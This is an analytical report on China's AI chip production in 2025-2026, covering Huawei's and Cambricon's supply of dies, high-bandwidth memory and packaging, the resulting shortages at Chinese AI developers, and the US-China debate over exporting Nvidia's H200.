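In 2024 and 2025, Huawei used dies from TSMC as well as SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought the wafers through an intermediary for about $500 million. At two dies per chip, the dies would be enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs, though Huawei also used some of them in the older, single-die 910B.

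In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of Taiwanese dies to run out within nine months. Huawei's 2025 shipments included these dies, so they overstate what SMIC could make at the time. SMIC's expansion will increase Huawei's total output only after it has replaced the Taiwanese dies.

### High-bandwidth memory

Huawei also used foreign memory to make its chips. The United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped seven million HBM stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline, according to Patel and colleagues, who put the total Chinese stockpile at 13 million. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese companies to use it up in 2026.

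China's production is small because HBM is much harder to make than ordinary memory. The manufacturer thins each memory die, etches thousands of vertical connections through it and bonds eight or more dies into a stack. If each layer and its connections have a 95% chance of surviving, only 66% of eight-layer stacks and 54% of 12-layer stacks will work.

The memory maker CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and had sent samples to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* then reported a delay to the second half of the year.

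In September, The Information reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation of memory in the H200. Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon were testing it and could use it in products from 2027. But The Investor, which summarised the report, added that yields were low and CXMT remained an estimated three to five years behind the leaders. Samsung and SK Hynix had already moved on to HBM4, the next generation.

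CXMT's sales can be a misleading measure of this progress. Its revenue rose more than sevenfold in the third quarter of 2026, to 118.7 billion yuan, about 34 times Cambricon's. Zhang reported that the company attributed the increase to new capacity, faster production growth and higher prices during a shortage of ordinary memory. Epoch AI estimates that HBM accounts for only about 9% of CXMT's wafer capacity in 2026. High prices for ordinary memory give CXMT money to invest in HBM, but they also mean it gives up more profit when it switches production lines to HBM.

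CXMT's HBM production should still grow quickly. SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, estimates that it will rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Those wafers take about five months to become finished AI chips, so much of the growth planned for late 2026 won't increase chip output until 2027.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will be enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's 950DTs in 2026. It assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's HBM and all the HBM from XMC, a smaller producer. CXMT's remaining quarter would be enough for only about 70,000 similar chips from all the other designers combined. Cambricon alone wanted to ship 500,000, so it must have relied mostly on stockpiled or smuggled memory, or on chips that don't need HBM.

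### Packaging

The final step in making an AI chip is packaging, which joins the dies and memory. Sources disagree about how much it holds China back. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies can't match the packaging technology Nvidia gets from TSMC, but Epoch AI considers packaging a relative strength for China, which has experienced companies such as JCET and good access to foreign equipment. Both can be true, since experience with simpler chips doesn't guarantee high yields on large packages.

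Packaging failures waste parts that have already passed their tests. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% for Huawei's 2025 chips. At that rate, Huawei uses 40 stacks of HBM to make four working 910Cs, which contain only 32 stacks in total. A higher packaging yield would therefore let Huawei make more chips from the same supply of HBM.

### What Huawei can ship

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from about 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to make the same number. Epoch AI's breakdown shows how Huawei gets around the HBM shortage.

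| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of the chips don't use HBM, and only 16% use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate of smuggled memory is speculative, because it inferred the quantity from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

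Patel and colleagues had been much more pessimistic. In September 2025 they predicted that Huawei wouldn't be able to make even one million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. The 950PR largely explains the difference. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for serving leading models on a large scale, but Huawei built the 950PR for the part of inference that needs less bandwidth.

Based on shipments so far, 1.5 million looks ambitious but possible. IDC counted 572,000 in the first half of 2026, so Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half, or 62% more, while introducing the 950DT and running out of foreign HBM.

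### Cambricon's target and its stockpile

Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its strongest models, the Siyuan 590 and 690, according to Tom's Hardware. That target is more than four times IDC's estimate of 116,000 for 2025. Cambricon's revenue suggests it will fall well short. China Economic Review, citing Caixin, attributes the company's slower growth in the second quarter to supply constraints and domestic competition.

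Cambricon's accounts show that it has bought a great deal in advance. Its inventories were worth 8.248 billion yuan at the end of June, and its prepayments to suppliers had risen steeply. Its gross margin in the first half was about 55%, which implies that the goods it sold in those six months cost about 2.7 billion yuan to make. The inventories were equal to about 18 months of sales at that pace.

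If Cambricon's inventories consisted entirely of finished chips, it would have about 300,000 of them. That is hard to believe, because its third-quarter revenue corresponds to only about 59,000 chips, and in a severe shortage it would presumably have sold many more if it had them ready. The inventories more likely include a lot of memory, wafers and half-finished products, though some could be complete systems that customers haven't yet accepted.

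A large inventory can be a sign of a bottleneck. A company with working dies but too little high-bandwidth memory has to store the dies until the memory arrives, and Tom's Hardware warned that this could happen to part of Cambricon's planned output. Rising component prices also increase the value of an inventory without adding any chips.

Cambricon's prepayments show that it expects to need more supplies and has the money to reserve them, but not when the suppliers will deliver or how many dies will work. If all 15 designers pay SMIC in advance, most will still have to wait, because the payments don't give SMIC more machines in the short term.

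### Chinese output against the Nvidia chips it would replace

Huawei's 1.5 million chips would together match the arithmetic speed of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the figure is the same for H200s. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, which would bring the total for all Chinese designers to the equivalent of about 1.1 million H200s in 2026.

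That is more than the 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington had approved for China by the end of May. But Chinese companies are already using the domestic chips, so replacing Nvidia's would take additional production. To add the equivalent of the two million H200s on order, Chinese designers would have to nearly triple the computing power they produce now. If buyers intended to spread those orders over two years, production would need to nearly double from its 2026 level.

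A comparison by memory bandwidth gives a similar result. Based on the specifications of its three chip models, Huawei's 2026 output would have the combined bandwidth of about 800,000 H200s. The 950PR's slow memory cancels out the 950DT's advantage in inference. Neither comparison accounts for software, which usually lets customers get more out of Nvidia's chips.

TrendForce's forecasts suggest a larger Chinese supply. If its 79% domestic share of the AI server market also applied to the five million high-end chips it expects in 2026, Chinese companies would ship nearly four million. IDC's figures put domestic shipments at no more than about 1.3 million in the first half, so Chinese companies would have to ship at least about twice as many in the second. However, their share of chips may differ from their share of the server market.

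Replacing Nvidia within China is a much smaller task than matching its production worldwide. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, about 20 times the Chinese total. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make the equivalent of about one million H100s a year by 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. In an optimistic scenario for memory production, Huawei's output would rise to the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be far more than the number of H200s Chinese companies ordered in 2025, although their needs will have grown by then.

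### How the shortage affects Chinese AI developers

On 18 November 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had access to a smaller amount of advanced computing power, whether it rented or built capacity abroad, and that its next model might take longer to release. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that Lau considered domestic chips fully capable of handling inference. His colleague James Mitchell said these chips were producing far more tokens than the company had expected a year earlier.

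More spending can't quickly end the chip shortage. Tencent's capital spending reached 166.1 billion yuan (about $24 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined. A person close to the company said it would close some loss-making businesses to free resources for chips in 2027, according to 21世纪经济报道's *调查｜国产算力 涉过那条河* (2026). The article also reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects the shortage to last two more years. ByteDance, which spends even more than Tencent, still rents 60% to 70% of its computing power.

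Users have noticed the shortage as well. Caixin's *算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reported that people using DeepSeek's website and app ran into limits on conversations from 15 November. The limits began a day before Washington filed its rule on rented chips, so the rule can't have been their immediate cause. Caixin also described slower model updates across Chinese AI companies, some of which were trying to keep growing by selling office applications and other software built around their models.

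Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new Kimi users after releasing its K3 model because it lacked computing power. DeepSeek raised the price of V4-Pro, which 虎嗅网's *没有英伟达，大模型也能跑？* (2026) links to its limited supply of high-end chips. DeepSeek is planning a cluster of 160,000 chips in Inner Mongolia, but it isn't due to start operating until 2027 or 2028. Filling it with Huawei chips would take more than a tenth of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

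Domestic chips have kept some services running. Z.AI has an inference cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips that handles all online traffic for its GLM-5.3-Flash model, according to 虎嗅网. In July, Sugon, a server maker that works with Hygon, opened another domestic cluster that it says can support more than 100,000 chips. Developers can therefore use domestic chips to serve users, though they don't have enough of them, and they still rely heavily on Nvidia chips to develop new models.

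In interviews for 凤凰网's *国产大模型的黄仁勋变量* (2026), researchers at Chinese AI companies described how the chip shortage affects training. One at a large technology company could use more than 1,000 chips at peak times but thought even ten times as many might not be enough for large experiments. Another said their company had enough chips for now and that they ran simple tests on old H20s to save Blackwell chips for harder work. Large companies can draw on chips they bought earlier, so the shortage slows their research without stopping it.

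The independent developers have less room for error. A researcher at one of them said it could take half a day to get one or two servers for an experiment. The company could still train its next model by using all its chips for a single run, but it couldn't try several approaches at once, and a failed run would delay the whole programme.

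## Did Beijing's pressure cause the boom, or did US controls and AI demand?

Demand for AI computing and US export controls explain most of the 2025 boom in Chinese-designed chips. Beijing's pressure became decisive later, and is the main reason Nvidia didn't win back its Chinese customers in 2026, when Washington was willing to license the H200. It is harder to establish how much that pressure added to Chinese designers' sales, because limited production would have held those sales down anyway.

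### What each explanation predicts

If US controls caused the boom, Chinese designers' sales should rise when the US tightens its rules and weaken when it loosens them. Ray Wang, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, told Paoli in August 2025 that Nvidia had the better hardware but basically couldn't sell it in China, which left a big gap for Chinese competitors.

If Beijing's pressure caused the boom, Chinese chip designers should keep gaining market share even when Nvidia is free to export a better chip, and Chinese companies should be passing up chips they want. If AI demand caused it, all suppliers' sales should grow at about the same rate, leaving the domestic share roughly unchanged.

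Observers have often named several causes. *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek* (Yeo and Li, 2025) attributed Cambricon's results to Beijing's encouragement of domestic technology and to the AI boom that followed DeepSeek's success. The technology analyst Rui Ma, quoted by Advisor Perspectives, thought sanctions and policy both helped, but that market conditions did the most to make companies move quickly.

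### What the timing shows

Cambricon is the most useful test case because it publishes quarterly results and sells little besides AI chips.

| Quarter | US policy | Chinese policy | Cambricon's revenue (billion yuan) | Change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | H20 legal | Mild guidance against the H20 | 1.11 | – |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | H20 needs a licence | Mild guidance | 1.77 | +59% |
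| Jul–Sep 2025 | H20 licences promised | H20 and RTX Pro 6000D blocked | 1.73 | −2% |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | H200 sales announced | Stricter customs checks | 1.89 | +9% |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | H200 licensing rules issued | H200 stopped, then conditionally approved | 2.88 | +53% |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | H200 licences granted | Imports still held back | 3.11 | +8% |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | H200 shipments under way | Small quantities let in | 3.53 | +14% |

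Cambricon's revenue grew 44-fold in the first half of 2025, before Washington offered the H200 and before Beijing's toughest measures. The growth also began before the US required a licence for the H20. Between January and March, while Nvidia could still sell H20s, Cambricon's revenue was already about 17 times that of the whole first half of 2024.

Nvidia's sales in China were growing at the same time. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) describes Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushing to buy H20s to run DeepSeek's models, and puts Nvidia's H20 sales for 2024 at $12–15 billion. Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025, well above the 2024 pace, though customers may have been stockpiling some of those chips. Growth at both suppliers is what one would expect if AI demand caused the boom.

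Older US controls still mattered because they had already kept Nvidia's best chips out of China and given buyers a reason to find a second supplier. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told Paoli that Cambricon had gone from "tiny to small". ByteDance apparently accounted for most of Cambricon's sales, so the 44-fold growth mostly reflects one company's purchasing decision. Beijing's pressure, US controls and AI demand could all have influenced that decision.

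Demand alone would not have let Chinese designers overtake Nvidia. In early 2025, when US rules allowed H20 sales to China and Beijing only mildly discouraged buying the chip, Nvidia's quarterly H20 sales were about 30 times Cambricon's entire revenue.

The two governments then swapped positions on the H20 in the summer of 2025. Cambricon's revenue barely changed for the rest of the year, then rose 53% in early 2026. Chips take months to make, so the increase could be a delayed effect of Beijing's pressure. It could equally be a delayed response to the US restrictions of April 2025, or the result of SMIC delivering more wafers.

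Biren's revenue began growing rapidly earlier, in the second half of 2025. Tom's Hardware attributes the growth to US controls that made Nvidia and AMD stop supplying China. That is only part of the explanation, because for most of those six months Beijing was also blocking the H20, the main Nvidia chip that Washington was prepared to license.

Events in 2026 are stronger evidence that Beijing's pressure mattered. Nvidia reported that Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the H200s its licences covered, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge related to the chip in the six months to late July.

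The US government caused some of the delay. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, an analysis by Wang and Delach for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the State Department held up H200 exports in early February by pushing for tighter terms. But by the end of May the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 chips. If US controls alone had been protecting Chinese chip designers, Nvidia should have returned as a serious competitor around then.

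In November 2026 Washington restricted rentals of Nvidia chips abroad, while Beijing wasn't known to have changed its import policy. Within weeks Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers. One would expect this shift if US controls drive buyers to Chinese chips, although the evidence so far consists of plans rather than deliveries.

Unit sales also suggest that demand was not the only cause. By IDC's count, the Chinese market was no bigger in units in the first half of 2026 than in an average half of 2025, so domestic suppliers sold more chips by taking a larger share. TrendForce's forecast of fast growth in high-end chips is more consistent with demand as a cause. But Nvidia's unit sales in China fell by 44% while its worldwide sales boomed, so something other than demand determined who supplied Chinese buyers.

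Beijing's pressure, US controls and AI demand reinforced one another, so their contributions can't be separated into percentages that add up to 100. If AI demand had been weaker, there would have been little need for second-best domestic chips. If the US had never restricted Nvidia, Beijing would have had to refuse chips much better than the H200. And if Beijing had let the H200 in, Chinese companies would have bought a great many.

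### Why shortages hide the effect of pressure

A designer can sell only as many chips as its foundry makes. If buyers already want more than that, pressure from Beijing lengthens the queue without increasing sales. Suppose buyers want 1.3 million domestic chips without that pressure and 1.8 million with it. If foundries can make no more than 1.3 million, sales are the same in both cases.

| Chips the industry can make | Sold without pressure | Sold with pressure | Added by pressure |
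|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| 1.6 million | 1.3 million | 1.6 million | 300,000 |
| 2 million | 1.3 million | 1.8 million | 500,000 |

Beijing's pressure has the same effect on buyers in every row, but it doesn't affect sales until production catches up. Someone looking only at the first row might wrongly conclude that the pressure had no effect.

Chinese designers were probably close to that situation in 2025. That August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, estimated that the company could sell $2–5 billion of H20s in a quarter if geopolitical obstacles cleared. That was eight to twenty times Cambricon's revenue for the quarter. Even with Huawei's larger output, domestic suppliers would have struggled to meet that much extra demand quickly.

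Beijing's pressure can still affect prices, prepayments and which designers get orders. Cambricon's estimated revenue per chip barely changed between 2025 and the first half of 2026. The estimates are too rough to show a small price rise, but they rule out one close to the tripling of unofficial H200 server prices. Pressure may have mattered more for second-tier designers such as Biren and Iluvatar CoreX, whose chips would be among the first dropped if buyers could freely import H200s.

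Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be roughly 800,000 to 1.2 million chips at the power use of Nvidia's own servers. If this estimate is right, smuggling exposed Chinese designers to far more competition from Nvidia than legal sales suggest, and AI demand would explain more of their growth.

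The public evidence for that estimate is indirect. China records importing far more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there, because many arrive through other countries. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, and Nanos and colleagues infer the presence of AI chips largely from average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit. Reuters' sources described unofficial H200 shipments as small, but they were not discussing other restricted chips.

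### The case for selling

Jensen Huang has made the best-known argument for selling Nvidia chips to China. He returned as Nvidia's chief executive in late November 2026, 11 days after resigning amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese intelligence operation. On 1 December he told congressional investigators that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market where it could build up its production, technology and standards. He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier, according to EconoTimes.

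Software is central to this argument because every engineer who writes for Huawei's chips instead of CUDA helps improve Huawei's software for the next customer. Two days later, Huang told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America benefits when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He also wanted American buyers to get the most advanced chips first and to have access to more of them than buyers in any other country.

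The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington research institute, expected H200 exports to divert revenue from Chinese competitors and help fund the next generation of American chips (ITIF, 2025). It opposed the 25% fee because it thought the fee would undermine that aim. Writing for ITIF after the Nvidia scandal, Castro (2026) made a similar case in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, preferring targeted enforcement to sweeping new restrictions.

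Taking revenue from Chinese chip designers is a better reason to sell H200s to China than funding Nvidia is. At $27,000 each, 879,000 H200s would bring in about $24 billion. That is less than 6% of Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue at its October pace, but at least twice what all Chinese suppliers together probably earned from AI chips in the first half of 2026. Chinese designers would lose much less than $24 billion, though, because companies short of computing power might buy H200s in addition to domestic chips.

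Some critics of the controls think it's too late to win the market back. Brookings argued in June 2026 that Washington's reversals had convinced Chinese authorities that American suppliers were unreliable. It warned the US against extending controls to other countries, where American companies still had an advantage. Mueller argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the US is creating the rival it fears by pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers, even though Beijing is also steering them there.

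### The case for withholding

Supporters of US controls think Beijing would build up its own chip industry whatever Washington did. China launched a $47 billion state semiconductor fund in May 2024, before its first known guidance against the H20. Four days after Trump announced H200 sales, Bloomberg reported that China was considering up to $70 billion in further incentives for chipmakers, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. On this view, selling H200s would help China through its shortage without weakening its resolve to replace Nvidia. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* predicts that Chinese companies will drop Nvidia once domestic production catches up.

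They also argue that the chips would give China computing power it can't produce itself. The Council on Foreign Relations said the H200 was more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip then available in China. It added that a buyer can combine large numbers of weaker chips into a world-class data centre. If all 879,000 approved chips had reached Chinese users and matched the H200's performance, they would have added about 80% to the computing power that Chinese designers were expected to produce in 2026.

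In a July 2026 policy statement, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposed selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, while Huang's company, Nvidia, would profit from supplying them. Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative policy group American Compass, told a House committee in January 2026 that advanced computing offers economic and military advantages, so the US should deny it to its adversaries. He noted that this wording came from the Trump administration.

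The two sides also disagreed about how strong Huawei was. White House officials had reportedly supported H200 sales partly because Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as a comparable Nvidia system. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, questioned that reasoning in a December 2025 letter to the Commerce Department (House Select Committee on China, 2025). The Huawei system is fast because it links so many chips, so its performance is weak evidence of how much computing power Huawei can supply. Moolenaar also cited evidence that Huawei's flagship chip relied on parts made in Taiwan and South Korea.

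Huang's side tends to measure success by who supplies China, while supporters of controls look at how much computing power China has. Controls can increase Huawei's sales and reduce China's total computing power at the same time. If Chinese companies received 879,000 H200s and domestic designers lost a fifth of their 2026 output as a result, China would still gain about 60% more new computing power than without the imports. Selling the chips would then weaken China only if domestic designers' lost revenue and programmers' reliance on CUDA slowed China's chip industry enough in later years to outweigh that gain.

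Washington hasn't decided which result it wants. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described the goal of the controls and the measure of their success as unresolved. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) still predicted that the US would likely end up somewhere between bargaining with China over technology and strictly enforcing its controls.

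### What 2026 tested

Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports the view that it would favour its own industry. In December 2025, the analyst Gregory Allen confidently told Semafor that Nvidia would sell a lot of chips to China because Huawei's were "lousy". Chinese companies did want Nvidia's chips, but their government did not let them buy many. Nvidia probably sold fewer than 100,000 H200s, judging by its revenue.

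In December 2025, Huang said China wouldn't accept degraded chips, according to Fortune (2025). By May 2026, he was blaming US controls for the lost market and said Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reported. Washington did block Blackwell sales to China, so nobody knows whether Beijing would have rejected those chips too. But Beijing held back most H200s, even though they were far better than the H20.

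Beijing's refusal doesn't show what it would have done if the US had never imposed controls. By 2026 Chinese officials had seen Washington reverse its H20 policy more than once. Wang and Delach cite a December 2025 commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, which argued that a temporary loosening of controls couldn't restore trust. US controls may thus have strengthened Beijing's existing preference for domestic chips.

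The argument that American chips would keep China dependent remains mostly untested, because so few reached China. It also has a practical weakness, because Chinese officials know about the strategy and can work against it. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US wanted to sell China enough to get it "addicted" to American technology. Paoli reported that the comments intensified the dispute when Beijing told companies to stop using the H20. Beijing allows Nvidia chips mainly where it thinks domestic ones aren't yet good enough, which limits how many customers Nvidia can keep.

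Events in 2026 also didn't test how much a large supply of H200s would help China's military or its AI companies. The November limits on rented chips offer some indirect evidence. Brookings had considered the reported use of Nvidia chips abroad too marginal to show real dependence, but Moonshot and Z.AI reported disruption and delays within weeks of losing access. Those reports are hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that restrictions haven't slowed Chinese AI. AEI's *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026) argues that China's technology companies would lose the most if Huang's support for their AI ambitions faded.

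Supporters of controls also got some numbers wrong. The Atlantic Council repeated a Trump administration estimate that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. IDC estimated that Huawei shipped about four times as many that year, though its count includes older models and probably many chips with Taiwanese dies. CFR expected that Huawei would make nothing as good as the H200 for at least two years, but the Ascend 960DT may match the H200 in early 2027, little more than a year after that forecast.

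### Is the policy good for China?

Chinese commentators have debated the H200 along similar lines. Supporters of buying it argue that China has engineers and applications but lacks computing power, so it trains models more slowly and can serve fewer users. Opponents worry about relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off, and about Nvidia taking orders that domestic designers need to improve their products. According to Wang and Delach, a July 2025 interview in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, also included a warning that CUDA locks customers in. Chinese opponents of the H200 therefore largely agree with Huang about how Nvidia's software works.

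Brookings compares Beijing's policy to its treatment of payment cards. In the early 2000s China refused to let Visa and Mastercard process domestic payments, although their networks were better than the local one, UnionPay. Merchants put up with worse service while UnionPay improved. By the time Mastercard processed its first domestic transaction in 2024, UnionPay was as good as its foreign rivals. The case suggests that Beijing may protect an industry it considers important even when the US isn't restricting exports.

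AI chips are a harder case because UnionPay had about two decades to catch up in a business where a good network stays useful for years, while Nvidia releases much faster chips every year or two. Chinese shops with poor card terminals were also mostly competing with other Chinese shops that had the same problem, but Moonshot and Alibaba compete with American companies that can buy Nvidia's newest chips.

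Beijing may accept being slightly behind, since Brookings argues that Chinese authorities care more about spreading capable AI through the economy than about having the best model. A factory that uses AI to inspect parts, for example, may not need the world's best model. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the US, and by some estimates its models cost users a sixth of what American companies charge. But cheap models still need chips, and the chip shortage has already forced some Chinese companies to limit their users or raise prices.

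Blocking imports to protect domestic chipmakers harms China most while domestic production is low. If 600,000 H200s really were waiting in Hong Kong, they could have added more than half as much computing power as the chips Chinese designers were expected to produce in 2026. Letting them in would probably have taken few immediate sales from those designers, since buyers wanted more chips than the designers could make.

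The long-term calculation is less one-sided. An H200 installed in 2026 could still be running in 2029, when Chinese factories may have many more chips to sell, and its owner would have written more code for CUDA by then. Beijing admits small numbers for training, which limits this risk while relieving the worst shortages. A Heritage Foundation commentary, summarised in EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026), likewise describes Beijing as wanting Nvidia out eventually but needing its chips for now.

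Protection could also make Chinese designers complacent, since a buyer that can't get an H200 has to accept a chip that is late or hard to program. Competition among more than a dozen domestic designers reduces this danger. Huawei is a bigger concern because it is the largest domestic supplier and also competes with Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in cloud computing and AI models. Brookings suggests that these companies might want Nvidia chips partly to avoid depending on Huawei. Some are designing their own chips, but these need the same scarce foundry capacity.
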